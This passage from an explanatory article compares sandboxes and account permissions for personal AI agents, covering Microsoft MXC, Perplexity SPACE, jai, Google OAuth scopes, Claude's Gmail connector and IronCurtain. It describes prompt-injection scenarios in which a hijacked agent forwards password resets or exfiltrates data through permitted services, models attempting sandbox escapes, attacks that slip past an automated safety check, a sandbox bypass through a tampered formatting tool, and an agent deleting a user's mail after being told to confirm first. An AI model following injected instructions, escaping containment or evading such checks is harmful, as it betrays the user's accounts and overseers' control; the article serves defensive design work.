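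Developers write their limits in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and MXC translates them into the chosen container's controls. Microsoft's documentation for the preview includes an example policy for a one-line Python program that prints a greeting. The policy has four main settings.

| Setting | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `readonlyPaths` | The folders that hold the developer's tools | The program can use Python but cannot alter it |
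| `readwritePaths` | Folders for temporary files | The program can save its working files there |
| `allowOutbound` | `false` | The program cannot open connections to the outside |
| `timeoutMs` | `30_000` | The program has 30 seconds to run |

The policy does not mention the user's documents, so the agent cannot access them. MXC refuses access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised.

A similar policy could handle part of the dinner errand. The developer would add the menu to the read-only list and no other documents, giving the agent much less access than the workspace's six folders do. Sending the invitation is harder to confine because the agent has to contact the mail service. A rule about network destinations that allows the invitation to the friend would also allow a tax return addressed to a stranger, since both go to the same server.

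The June preview was not ready to contain hostile code. Microsoft warned that some of the policies it generated were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any MXC policy as a security boundary. On Windows, the preview did not support the setting that blocks outside connections, so the third line of the example would not have protected a Windows user. By October, Microsoft presented control over network destinations as part of the released product, but the microVM option was still experimental.

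Writing a policy requires knowing what an agent will need, which is difficult for the reasons Christodorescu and colleagues gave. If a policy leaves out one necessary file, the agent gets stuck. MXC therefore has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything the policy does not allow. Learning mode does the same and also records each blocked attempt in a report, so the developer can see what was missing. Permissive mode allows these operations and records them, although Windows' other protections still apply. According to Clubic, the reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

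These modes suit an agent that does the same kind of work every day. After a week of website updates, the report will probably contain most of the files and addresses that work requires. A personal agent's tasks keep changing, so a policy that grows with every report will end up nearly as broad as the access it was meant to replace. The developer also has to read the reports critically, because a refused attempt may come from a hostile instruction rather than a legitimate task.

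How much MXC protects also depends on whether the developer confines a single tool, a plugin or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which a coding agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. Anything outside the container keeps the user's access. OpenClaw's own sandbox has the same weakness, since the Gateway stays outside it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that, on Windows, OpenClaw now uses MXC to secure the Gateway too.

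### Rules from developers and IT departments

With MXC, the program's developer and, in a company, the IT department decide what an agent may reach. Microsoft plans to let administrators add their own restrictions through Intune, its service for managing employees' devices, whatever the developer has allowed. Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, shows how this works in a private preview that covers process containers. An administrator creates a policy, applies it to every known agent that uses MXC or only to certain ones, and marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write.

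Nair also gives an example of why companies want such controls. An employer might block a worker's laptop from company email because the laptop does not meet its security rules, but the worker may still be able to ask an agent to fetch the messages. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, using its own access on behalf of someone whose access the company had withdrawn.

Other tools for companies match access more closely to the task. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft announced in October. An agent gets only the authority that an approved task needs, and that authority can shrink or expire when the task changes or ends. It can never exceed the user's own, and riskier actions can require approval from a verified person. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,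 compared capable models to "insider risks", the security industry's term for employees who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Giving agents separate identities also lets a security team cut off a compromised agent while the employee keeps working.

Administrators still have to decide what the rules should be. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) points out that Windows can enforce a limit on an agent in the finance department, but that the company must first decide whether that agent may combine spreadsheets from different clients. A large company can pay someone to make these decisions.

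Microsoft is offering its most precise controls to businesses before home users. An administrator with access to the Intune preview can make one folder read-only for one agent, while the settings page of the agent workspace offers only one choice covering six folders together. IlSoftware.it notes that users cannot install MXC from the Microsoft Store or turn it on in Windows' settings. They benefit from it when they use a program whose developer has built it in, on a recent enough version of Windows 11. By October these programs included OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and Replit, and Microsoft expected Anthropic's Claude Code and Manus to follow. Agents that do not use MXC can still reach everything their user's account can.

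In the GitHub Copilot app, users can turn on "Sandbox new sessions" in a project's settings, and new sessions in that project then run under restrictions that the app supplies. IlSoftware.it suggests testing these restrictions with files that contain nothing private. The user asks the agent to write a report in the project's folder, which should work, and then to open a test file outside that folder, which should fail. This advice is sensible for a programmer but demanding for someone who only wants help with a dinner invitation.

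For most people, choosing a folder is a more natural control than writing a policy in JSON. One of Microsoft's demonstrations uses Replit, a tool for building software with AI, to make a program that tidies files in a folder the user selects, and that selection sets the limit. MXC makes this possible, but each developer decides whether to offer it, and a developer who gives the agent the user's whole profile can still say that the product uses MXC.

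Microsoft has also announced that Windows will prompt users for permission, as smartphones do, when a program tries to use sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone. Users can review and change their answers later. Such prompts suit agents less well than ordinary programs, because an agent's job changes with each request.

### The consumer workspace a year later

The agent workspace itself has been slow to develop. On a support page last updated in December 2025, Microsoft describes it as a preview and promises more detailed security and privacy controls before general release. IlSoftware.it still called it experimental in October 2026, when MXC became generally available. Microsoft's other plans for agents in consumer Windows were also uncertain. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 taskbar agents* (2026) reported in April that "Ask Copilot", an optional search box from which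 users could start agents, might never ship.

The underlying design has progressed further than the consumer feature, as session containers, which also give an agent a separate account and desktop, are now part of a finished product. In the workspace, home users turn the feature on and decide on each agent's access to the six folders. With a session container, the developer chooses which files the agent can use, and users can change that only if the developer lets them.

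## Perplexity SPACE: disposable cloud computers for agents

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, runs its personal agent, Perplexity Computer, on temporary virtual machines in data centres, whereas Microsoft's agent workspace keeps the agent and the user on one computer. Perplexity Computer launched in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), it divides a goal into steps, uses more than 19 models, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, and works with email, Notion, Slack and other services.

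Punto Informatico's *Perplexity SPACE* reports that an outside company supplied the isolated environments for this work until July 2026. Perplexity then switched to its own system, SPACE (Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution). SPACE is unrelated to Perplexity Spaces, a collaboration feature now called Projects. According to Karo's *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (2026), Perplexity says that every Computer session runs on SPACE. OpenClaw's sandbox, by contrast, is off until the owner configures it.

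### The control plane, the server and the microVM

SPACE has three layers. The first, the control plane, is a central program that receives every request for a sandbox. When the user gives Computer a task, the control plane determines whether the task needs a new sandbox, selects where to run it and tracks its state. When the task ends, the control plane destroys the sandbox and everything inside it.

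The second layer is a set of services on each server, outside the sandboxes. They supply credentials when a task needs them and block network traffic to destinations the task's rules do not allow.

The agent's code runs in the third layer, a microVM with its own kernel. SPACE uses a microVM for every task, whereas Microsoft still labels its microVM option experimental. SPACE relies on Firecracker, open-source software that Amazon wrote for its cloud services because ordinary virtual machines started too slowly and containers isolated too weakly. Firecracker gives the code inside only a few simulated devices, so that code has fewer ways to escape. One program in the microVM communicates with the control plane, exchanging only operating signals such as start, pause and save.

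Perplexity treats any code the agent runs as potentially hostile. This is sensible for an agent that reads strangers' emails, since Manus ran a stranger's code after reading such an email. Even if hostile code takes over the whole microVM, the credentials and network rules remain outside it.

Perplexity also tested whether models could break out. Nine leading models made 118 attempts and none reached the host server, according to Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* (2026). This is a good result, but zero successes in 118 independent attempts would be compatible with a true escape rate of about 2.5%. The host also needs its own protection, because its services keep the privileges they need to manage virtual machines, storage and the network, according to menow.fr's *Perplexity ouvre SPACE, l’outil qui isole le code exécuté par ses agents*. A flaw in one of them could expose several users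 at once.

### Pausing and resuming

Destroying a sandbox removes any hostile program in it, but also deletes the agent's unfinished work. Kurt Mackey of the hosting company Fly.io, whom Willison quotes, calls disposable sandboxes obsolete because a coding agent has to rebuild its working environment each time. Fly.io sells a persistent alternative, but his complaint is fair for jobs that last days.

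SPACE handles such jobs by saving snapshots of the sandbox's files and live memory, as often as every minute. It keeps them for up to a week, so a user can stop in the middle of a task and resume it later in a new sandbox. This makes the sandboxes less disposable, because a snapshot can also bring back a tax return the agent has read or a hostile file it has downloaded.

SiliconANGLE reports that users supply their own encryption keys for stored data, and that revoking a key stops new sandboxes from reading that data. This protects snapshots but not data in a sandbox that is already running. Few home users manage encryption keys.

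In one week in July, SPACE created more than 1.25 million sandboxes and reconnected to existing ones 11.9 million times, or nearly ten times for each new sandbox. Goodtech's figure for October is several million sandboxes a day, which would mean more than tenfold growth in three months, unless the figure is actually weekly.

SPACE also starts sandboxes faster than the system it replaced. According to a Perplexity post reproduced by traeai (2026), the median time to create one fell from 185 to 60 milliseconds on the same traffic. Nine in ten were ready within 89 milliseconds, compared with 447 before. SPACE is faster partly because it prepares a pool of environments in advance. Users would not notice a delay this short, so there is little reason to offer a faster mode without the sandbox.

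### A task that needs a Google sign-in

Suppose the user asks Computer to arrange the dinner from the earlier example and uploads the menu. SPACE would handle the Google account roughly like this:

1. The control plane assigns the task a microVM, which contains the menu but no password or token for the account.
2. The user signs in to Google and approves the access. SPACE handles the sign-in so that the credential stays outside the microVM.
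3. The agent's code asks Google Calendar for the user's free evenings. The request carries no token.
4. The request reaches a proxy, a program on the server that relays network traffic. If the rules permit the destination, the proxy adds the token and sends the request on.
5. Google accepts the request, and the proxy passes the answer to the agent.
6. The agent sends the invitation in the same way, and the control plane then destroys the microVM.

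Engineers call the fourth step credential injection, which is unrelated to prompt injection. In Perplexity's Sandbox API, a related product for developers, the proxy picks the credential by the destination's domain name, according to NeuronFeed. Cloudflare, which also rents out sandboxes, gives developers a few lines of code that do the same, adding a secret token to each request to a company's private code repository.

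Credential injection prevents theft of the token, and a stolen token could work from any machine. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker's agent that searched one company's code and found a customer's OAuth token. Someone had deleted the token from the code, but it remained in the code's history and still worked. The agent used it to take administrator control of the customer's workspace.

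As with the credentials that OpenClaw protects, a hijacked agent can still use a token it cannot see. Suppose the agent reads the stranger's email while looking for the friend's address, and follows the instruction to forward password-reset messages. When it asks Google to send them, the proxy adds the token, just as it does for the invitation, because the request goes to a permitted destination. The agent could also delete mail or share a document with the stranger, if the user's sign-in covers those actions. Destroying the microVM afterwards would not recall the messages or undo the sharing.

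The network rules block some attacks, such as an upload to a server the attacker runs, but data can also leave through a permitted service. In the attack on Superhuman, the attacker used a Google Form, and the app's list of permitted destinations included the Google domain that hosts such forms. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* adds that blocking data theft does not prevent other harms, such as destructive changes.

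Perplexity's Comet browser, released in 2025, includes an agent that can act in the email and bank accounts the user has open. In August of that year, the browser company Brave showed that commands hidden in a web page could make the agent reveal email addresses and one-time passwords, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025). Running the agent in a microVM would not have prevented this, because the attack used access the agent legitimately had. Perplexity responded with BrowseSafe, a filter that detected 91% of attacks in its tests but only 76% of multilingual ones.

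A developer can also narrow what the agent may ask for. Cloudflare's *Concepts* describes a function that lists proposed code changes in one repository. The agent's code can call this function, which keeps the token, but cannot reach any other repository. For the dinner, one function could return free evenings and another could message only the friend. A hijacked agent would then be unable to message the stranger. But a developer has to write each function beforehand, and a personal agent's next errand may need one that does not exist. Google's own permissions determine how far the account itself can set such limits.

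Another option is human approval, which NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* requires, in a design for companies, for every action that changes something. In the dinner example, the user could refuse to let the agent forward the password resets, but would also have to approve the invitation.

### What hosting gives the user, and what it costs

Hosting spares users who do not program most of the work that OpenClaw's sandbox requires, since they do not have to install container software or edit a configuration file. Commands run in Perplexity's data centre cannot open a file on the user's laptop, such as a tax return, unless the user uploads it or connects the laptop. The agent can keep working while the laptop is off.

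One Perplexity product gives up much of this protection. Personal Computer, announced in March 2026, links the service to a Mac mini that the user keeps running. Its agent can reach all the files and apps on that machine, according to The Indian Express' *Perplexity unveils ‘Personal Computer’, an AI agent that manages your tasks* (2026). At launch it required a $200-a-month subscription, which came with 10,000 monthly credits. That price includes the use of the models, so it is a poor measure of what isolation costs. The Indian Express reports that Personal Computer asks for approval before sensitive actions, and The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Personal Computer" promises a tireless AI agent for $200 a month* mentions a kill switch, which might have helped Summer Yue when she was unable to stop her OpenClaw agent from her phone.

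The main drawback of hosting is that the user has to trust the provider. The menu, the calendar and any mail the agent reads leave the user's device and pass through Perplexity's servers. Some of that text may also go to the companies whose models Computer uses.

A provider that handles many people's accounts is also an attractive target. In November 2026 the attacker's agent that had found the stolen OAuth token also sent Perplexity about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching cloud credentials from an internal service, guessed at the names of secret files and tried to reach other customers' data. According to Perplexity's write-up, which Help Net Security quotes, the company's checks on outgoing addresses and permissions blocked every attempt, and Computer flagged the probing to the security team. Perplexity's users had no part in these defences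 and could not have strengthened them.

Users also depend on the provider's settings. Perplexity published SPACE's code under an open-source licence on 15 October 2026, so outsiders can now look for flaws in it. However, customers still cannot see which network rules apply to a particular task on Perplexity's servers. Running a private copy would solve this, but it requires a Linux machine with hardware virtualisation and a Docker setup that permits privileged containers. SPACE does not install directly on macOS. menow.fr considers it suitable for teams building their own services, but unnecessary for an agency that only wants summaries of its PDFs. Developers who would rather rent can also use Akamai, which has launched SPACE on its cloud.

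### jai: a light sandbox on the user's own machine

A computer scientist at Stanford wrote jai, a free sandbox for people who want to run an agent on the Linux machine they already use. mazieres (2026) publicised it in March with a forum post in *Go hard on agents, not on your filesystem*. jai has no hosted version and requires no account. After a one-time setup, the user types `jai` before the agent's usual command, so `jai codex` starts OpenAI's coding agent with limits on the files it can change. jai's *Run the agent. Keep your files* explains why it is this simple: "If containment isn't easier than YOLO mode, nobody will bother."

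By default, jai runs in casual mode, which mainly prevents damage. The agent can change files in the folder where the user started it. It can also see the rest of the user's home folder, but jai records any changes or deletions there separately and leaves the originals alone. The rest of the disk is read-only, apart from private temporary folders. An agent that tried to wipe the home folder would destroy only the folder it was working in and any others the user had opened to it.

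Casual mode does little to keep files secret because the agent still runs under the user's account and can read most of the user's files. The mode hides some well-known folders of secret keys, but jai's *Security Model* warns that nobody can list every sensitive file. For example, a text editor's backup copy of a hidden password file may remain visible.

Strict mode protects secrets better. It runs the agent under a separate account, as Microsoft's agent workspace does, and gives it an empty home folder. The agent can read folders the user grants and files that are open to every account. jai's *Modes* explains that strict mode is the default when the user names the sandbox, as in `jai -n claude claude`. A third mode, bare, is a weaker fallback for home folders on certain network drives.

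| | SPACE | jai, casual mode | jai, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | The provider's servers | The user's Linux machine | The user's Linux machine |
| Personal files within reach | Those the user uploads or connects | Most of the user's files | Folders the user grants |
| Network access | Only permitted destinations | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Keys to online accounts | Outside the sandbox | Within the agent's reach if it uses them | Within the agent's reach if it uses them |

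Because jai does not restrict the network, an agent in casual mode that reads a hostile web page could find the tax return and upload it. In the dinner example, strict mode would keep the tax return out of reach if the user gave the agent access only to a folder containing the menu. But the agent would need a token for the Google account inside the sandbox, and if hijacked, it could send that token to the stranger. SPACE protects the user better against the stranger than jai does in this case.

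An advantage of jai is that an agent can sort a folder of bank statements without the user uploading the folder to a cloud computer. But whatever the agent reads still goes to the company that hosts the model, unless the model runs on the same machine.

Few people outside programming could use jai. It needs Linux kernel 6.13 or later, according to its *FAQ*, and the user has to know which folder a command line is in, because that is the folder the agent can change. Its documentation recommends a proper container or virtual machine for untrusted code, or when an escape would have severe consequences, as with medical records.

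Codex, another local tool, has its own sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the standard workspace setting lets commands read widely, as jai's casual mode does, but blocks the network so that they cannot upload what they read. OpenAI also describes how an agent could get around such limits by altering a code-formatting tool stored in the project's folder. The user's editor might then run the altered tool outside the sandbox the next time the user saves a file. The same trick could work against jai, which also lets agents change the working folder.

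Strong isolation is also possible without a cloud provider. The open-source project microsandbox runs microVMs on a user's own Mac, Linux or Windows computer and can keep credentials outside them. Its makers offer it to developers as a component for their own software.

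## Gmail, Calendar and Drive: how finely an account can be shared

Even a sandbox as strong as a microVM doesn't protect an online account the agent is allowed to use, which is a serious limitation.

### Why a sandbox is not enough

Access to a mailbox is worth more to many attackers than access to a laptop. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) calls email "the nerve center of my life" and notes that many services send password resets there.

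A hijacked agent can forward those resets to a stranger without escaping the sandbox, because the sandbox lets its requests to Google through, as SPACE would. Stronger isolation would not prevent this, and neither the attack on Superhuman AI nor the loss of Summer Yue's email involved a breakout. A sandbox could even do harm by reassuring people enough to connect accounts they would otherwise have kept from an agent. On this view, developers should spend less effort on microVMs and more on account permissions.

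An agent needs a sandbox as well as narrow account permissions. Suppose Google lets an agent see only the user's free and busy times, but the agent runs unconfined on the user's laptop, as OpenClaw does by default. The agent can bypass that limit by opening the user's browser, which is already signed in to Google, and reading the mail there, or it can try to copy the login cookies. A sandbox keeps the agent from going around the account's permissions, and those permissions limit what it can do from inside the sandbox.

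### From the consent screen to the token

OAuth lets an app use part of an account without receiving the password. The developer first registers the app with Google, receives an ID and a secret that identify the app, and declares the scopes it needs. Google describes each scope as a short text string that specifies the service, the kind of data and the level of access.

When the user connects the app, it opens a Google page and passes along the list of requested scopes. The user signs in, and Google shows a consent screen that describes the access. If the user agrees, Google gives the app a temporary code, which the app sends back with its own secret in exchange for an access token. The app attaches this token to each later request, and Google checks that the token's scopes cover the request.

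An app's developer chooses which scopes it requests, so a narrow scope helps only if the app requests it. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of n8n, a tool for automating tasks, wanted to let it read mail and do nothing else. The user had set up the Google side correctly, but n8n's built-in Gmail connection also requested permission to write and change mail, and it failed unless the user granted everything. Other members suggested building a custom connection.

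An app's access also tends to outlast the task it was granted for. An access token usually expires after about an hour, but an app can request offline access, which gives it a second token that it can use to get new access tokens while the user is away. The permission then generally lasts until the user withdraws it in their Google account settings. None of Google's scopes for mail, calendars or files grants access for only a single day or task.

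### What the scopes allow

The reference page *Gmail, Calendar, and Drive permissions* lists 47 scopes for the three services. The table shows the ones that matter most for a personal agent, with shortened names.

| Service | Scope | What the app can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.send` | Send mail as the user |
| | `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the text |
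| | `gmail.readonly` | Read all mail and settings |
| | `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail |
| | `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the bin |
| | `mail.google.com` | All of this, and immediate permanent deletion |
| Calendar | `calendar.events.freebusy` | See free and busy times on every calendar the user can access |
| | `calendar.events.owned` | See, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns |
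| | `calendar.app.created` | Create new calendars and manage the events on them |
| | `calendar` | See, change, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access |
| Drive | `drive.file` | Create files, and see, edit and delete the specific files the user uses with the app |
| | `drive.readonly` | See and download every file |
| | `drive` | See and manage every file |

Gmail has no scope that limits an app to one label, one sender or one thread. The `gmail.labels` scope lets an app see and edit the labels themselves, not read the messages under one. The closest option is a group of scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, which let an add-on view messages while the user is interacting with it. These scopes suit a button that summarises the open email, but not an agent that works while the user is elsewhere.

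Calendar's scopes are more finely divided. An app can see free and busy times without titles or guests, and Cronofy, a scheduling service, offers a connection that requests little more than this. But no scope covers just one existing calendar chosen by the user, so a person with separate work, family and medical calendars cannot use a scope to share only the family one. The `calendar.app.created` scope lets an agent manage calendars it has made itself, which is a good way to let it add events without touching any others.

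Only Drive lets the user share a single item. Google provides a file picker, a window where the user selects files for the app. Selecting a file both identifies it and gives permission to use it, much like one of Hardy's capabilities. Google's *DriveScopes* describes this permission, `drive.file`, as including the power to edit and delete, and it has no read-only version. According to Google, an app can also go back to files the user selected earlier, so an agent that has handled fifty errands may still have access to the files from all of them.

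Microsoft's mail permissions for Outlook are about as coarse as Gmail's, but they separate drafting from sending. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an app read, draft, change and delete mail, while sending requires `Mail.Send`. An Outlook user can therefore let an agent write drafts without letting it send them, whereas Gmail's scope for drafts includes sending. Both companies have a permission that excludes the text of messages, but their standard permissions apply to the whole mailbox and cannot be limited to a particular sender.

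### The dinner invitation in real scopes

Suppose the menu is in Google Drive instead of on the laptop. The narrowest scopes for the errand are these:

| Step | Narrowest scope | Excess access |
|---|---|---|
| Find an evening | `calendar.events.freebusy` | Free and busy times on all dates and on every calendar the user can see |
| Address the invitation | `contacts.readonly`, or none if the user types the address | The whole address book |
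| Send it | `gmail.send` | Permission to send anything to anyone |
| Attach the menu | `drive.file` | Permission to change or delete the menu, and to create other files |
| Read the friend's answer | `gmail.readonly` | Every other message in the mailbox, and its settings |

The first four steps are safer than Gmail's coarse scopes might suggest. The agent cannot read the mailbox, so it never sees the stranger's email and has no password resets to forward. If the menu contained hidden instructions, the agent could send embarrassing messages in the user's name or pass on the address book, but it could not reach most of the user's secrets.

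The last step undoes most of this, because the agent needs permission to read all mail in order to read one reply, and it already has permission to send. It then has the lethal trifecta until the user disconnects the app, even after the dinner is over. With `gmail.metadata`, the agent could see that the friend had replied but not what the reply said. The simplest solution is for the user to read the reply and tell the agent whether the evening suits. That takes a few seconds for one dinner, but someone who wants an agent to handle forty messages a day would have to read them all themselves.

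### Ways around coarse permissions

The user can give the agent its own Google account and never connect the main one, just as Microsoft's agent workspace gives an agent its own Windows account. Sharing between Google accounts allows finer control than Google's scopes do. The user can share one calendar with the agent's account, showing only free and busy times, and share a single file for viewing only. If the agent emails a friend of the user, the reply goes to the agent's mailbox, so the agent can read that conversation without seeing any of the user's other mail. Strangers can also write to the agent's address, but its account holds much less for them to steal.

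The agent cannot look up what the friend said about restaurants last year or do chores such as clearing out the user's main inbox. The friend also gets an invitation from an unfamiliar address, which a careful person might take for phishing.

**Forwarding selected messages.** A user who has set up such a mailbox can send it copies of particular messages, by hand or with a Gmail filter. A filter can select messages by sender or subject, which the scopes cannot do. The filter has to match the friend's full address, because the stranger in the example has the same first name. The agent must not hold `gmail.settings.basic`, which would let it edit the filters. Forwarding works well for predictable mail, such as travel bookings, but badly when the agent needs a message the user forgot to forward.

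An agent can be limited to writing drafts, which the user then sends. Gmail's scopes cannot enforce this limit, so the app, or software between the app and Gmail, has to. The agent then can't complete errands that need an email sent while the user is asleep, and the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the drafts. Stolen data can also leave without an email being sent. The attack on Superhuman AI used the address of an image, and an agent that can create calendar events could put stolen text in an invitation to a stranger. Attacks can also arrive through the calendar. Nylas warns that anyone who can invite the user to an event can write instructions in its description.

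Fowler describes someone who gives an agent read-only access to mail and runs it in an isolated environment with no internet connection. The agent writes its proposed replies to a plain text file, so HTML cannot hide anything from the person checking them. The agent has no way to send data out, though a hostile email can still distort its proposals. Fowler accepts that such an agent is far less capable. It could draft the dinner invitation from past emails, but it could not check a restaurant's website or find out whether the friend had replied since the last batch of mail arrived. If the model runs in a data centre, the mail also has to leave the isolated environment to reach it.

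The user can connect the mailbox to an intermediary service, which holds the Google token and gives the agent a separate, narrower credential. Nylas, which sells email and calendar connections to developers, can tie a credential to one connected account and withhold permission to send. It recommends read-only access for an agent that summarises the inbox, and calendar access without email for one that schedules meetings. Its tools for agents split sending into two steps, a confirmation and then the message itself. Because the agent calls both, the split protects the user only if the agent's software stops to ask a person in between.

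An intermediary could in principle go further and let the agent send mail only to the friend, or read only one thread. Of the five methods, this one leaves the agent able to do the most, provided that someone has written the right rules. The research system IronCurtain addresses that problem by checking each call against rules in plain English. But the intermediary still holds a token for the whole mailbox, so the user has to trust another company with it, and an attacker who breaks into that company's systems gets every customer's mail.

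### How Claude handles Gmail

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has been able to send mail from Gmail since August 2026. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* calls this the main feature missing from a connector that could already search and organise mail. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read mail, write drafts, send, reply, forward, and open attachments of up to about 12 megabytes. It can put messages in the bin but not delete them permanently, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*.

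The Google permission that a user grants when connecting an account lets Claude send email. A setting in Anthropic's own software controls whether Claude asks first, and Google does not enforce it. In October, Anthropic described approval as the default for every message Claude sends. By late November, it had added an exception for Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews Claude's actions and Claude can send email without the user seeing it.

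In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many paying customers who leave their settings alone will therefore no longer be asked by default to approve each message. Users who want to approve each one have to switch to Manual, or set the sending tools to "Always ask" where that option exists. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation can require approval.

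Anthropic has evidence that the check is better than a distracted human. In a study with Claude Code, it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than human reviewers did. Apollo Research, a safety company, then built attacks to get past the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These results make Auto mode a reasonable choice for coding, but they are weaker evidence about mail. A command that wipes a database is dangerous whoever runs it, but the danger of forwarding a bank statement depends on whether it goes to the user's accountant or to a stranger. The check would have a good chance of catching password resets forwarded during a dinner errand, because they have nothing to do with the request. Catching them would be harder if the user had asked Claude to deal with everything in the inbox. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

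Users can also disable individual tools. Someone who turns off sending, replying and forwarding gets an assistant that can draft emails but not send them, a restriction Google's scopes do not offer. They would also have to consider the Calendar and Drive connectors, since Claude can invite people to events and share files.

Another of Anthropic's help pages still describes the Gmail connector as read-only and unable to create, send or change messages. Anyone who relied on that page before connecting an account would be misinformed about what Claude can do.

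Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in July Claude became able to send Outlook mail. An administrator of the organisation's Microsoft accounts must first consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator must also turn on the new tools. A home user with Gmail makes the same decision alone, on one consent screen.

### Google's review of outside apps

Google sorts scopes into three tiers and reviews outside apps before they can request certain scopes from the public. Non-sensitive scopes, such as `drive.file`, need only basic verification. Sensitive scopes, such as `gmail.send`, need an additional review. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts nearly every scope for reading or drafting mail in the top tier, restricted, along with broad access to Drive.

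Apps that store or transmit data from restricted scopes on their servers must also pass a security assessment. In a verification email posted to a forum under the title *Private message regarding*, Google states the rule more broadly, saying that every app with restricted scopes must pass an assessment by an outside company every year.

For files, the review encourages developers to request narrower access. An app that uses `drive.file` avoids the assessment, and Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to ask for all of Drive if their users only upload, download or delete specific files. The policy can be awkward for tools that need wider access. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a discussion among users of rclone, a tool that copies and synchronises files, one participant understood Google to mean that working with existing files did not justify full access. Another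 could not see how rclone users would select files to share with the tool.

The tiers give developers much less reason to request narrow access to mail, because an app that can read only headers is in the same tier as one that can read and permanently delete everything, and both must go through the assessment. Nylas points out that `gmail.compose` triggers the assessment but `gmail.send` does not. A tool that prepares drafts for the user to check therefore faces a heavier review than one that can send mail to anyone.

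This requirement is hardest on small developers of safer tools. A filter that shows an agent only the conversation with the friend must still request access to the whole mailbox, because Gmail has no scope for a single conversation. Its developer must therefore go through the same yearly assessment as the developer of an agent that reads all the mail, which is much harder for a volunteer or a two-person firm than for a large company. Google's caution is still reasonable, because a badly secured filter would expose everything its users had tried to protect. A scope for a single thread or label would ease the problem by letting the filter work without access to the rest of the mailbox.

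Like Microsoft's signing requirement for Windows agents, the review vets the app and does little about prompt injection.

Makers of free software can avoid much of the process by having each user register a private project with Google and run the program themselves, as the n8n forum advised. The user can then choose exactly which scopes to request, a degree of control that most commercial agents don't offer. But the user has to create an ID and a secret in Google's developer console and copy the name of each scope by hand, and no outside assessor has examined the program that receives the token.

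## IronCurtain: access rules written in plain English

An intermediary between an agent and a Gmail account can let the agent email the user's friends but not strangers. Someone has to write that rule in a form a computer can apply, which most people can't do. IronCurtain, a free research prototype by the security researcher Niels Provos, runs on the user's own computer and lets the user write the rules in ordinary English. Provos released the first version on 20 February 2026.

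On IronCurtain's website, Provos blames online services more than the makers of agents. He argues that Google, Slack and Microsoft make it hard to create a limited identity for an agent, so an agent connected to someone's Gmail acts with that person's authority. He thinks the long-term fix is for the services themselves to offer limited identities, and that software like IronCurtain is a stopgap until they do.

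Provos argues in *IronCurtain*, the post that launched the project, that a language model cannot be trusted to enforce the rules, because a prompt that makes it block an action today may not do so tomorrow. With IronCurtain, ordinary software rather than the model would enforce a rule such as Summer Yue's "confirm before acting" by checking each deletion.

### How IronCurtain judges an action

IronCurtain's built-in agent acts by writing short TypeScript programs. Provos took the idea from Kenton Varda and Sunil Pai of Cloudflare, who argued that models are better at writing code than at issuing tool calls one at a time, because their training data contains far more real code than tool calls. Provos realised that this could also force every action through a single point.

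To send the dinner invitation, the agent writes a line of code that calls an email function with the friend's address and the text. The code runs in a V8 isolate, a sealed-off instance of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The code can't reach files or the network, and can only call functions IronCurtain provides. IronCurtain turns the call into an MCP request and passes it to a separate, trusted program that contains the policy engine. The policy engine allows the call, refuses it, or pauses and asks the user. If the call is allowed, an MCP server, a program that connects to a particular service, sends the email using the user's Google token. The agent never receives the token. Each MCP server runs in its own sandbox.

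According to IronCurtain's site, the engine judges each call in two phases. It first applies fixed protections that the user's rules cannot override. It refuses unknown tools and any attempt to change the rules or the audit log, and it allows file operations inside the agent's own working folder. It then checks each part of the call against the user's rules and applies the strictest result to the whole call. If the agent addresses the invitation to the friend and copies in a stranger, the engine asks the user about the whole message. If no rule covers a call, the engine refuses it.

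When the engine refuses an action, it also gives the model the reason. Provos hopes this will steer a model back when it has drifted from the user's instructions during a long conversation. The reason could help a confused model, but it would also show a hijacked one which action is blocked, and that model could then try another.

The engine can apply a rule about recipients because the call has labelled fields. In Provos's example, `gmail.sendEmail({to: "bob@example.com"})`, the address is in the `to` field, so the engine can look it up in a list of contacts. Network rules like those in Microsoft's containers can't distinguish between recipients. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could find the address, but somebody would have to program it to read each service's requests.

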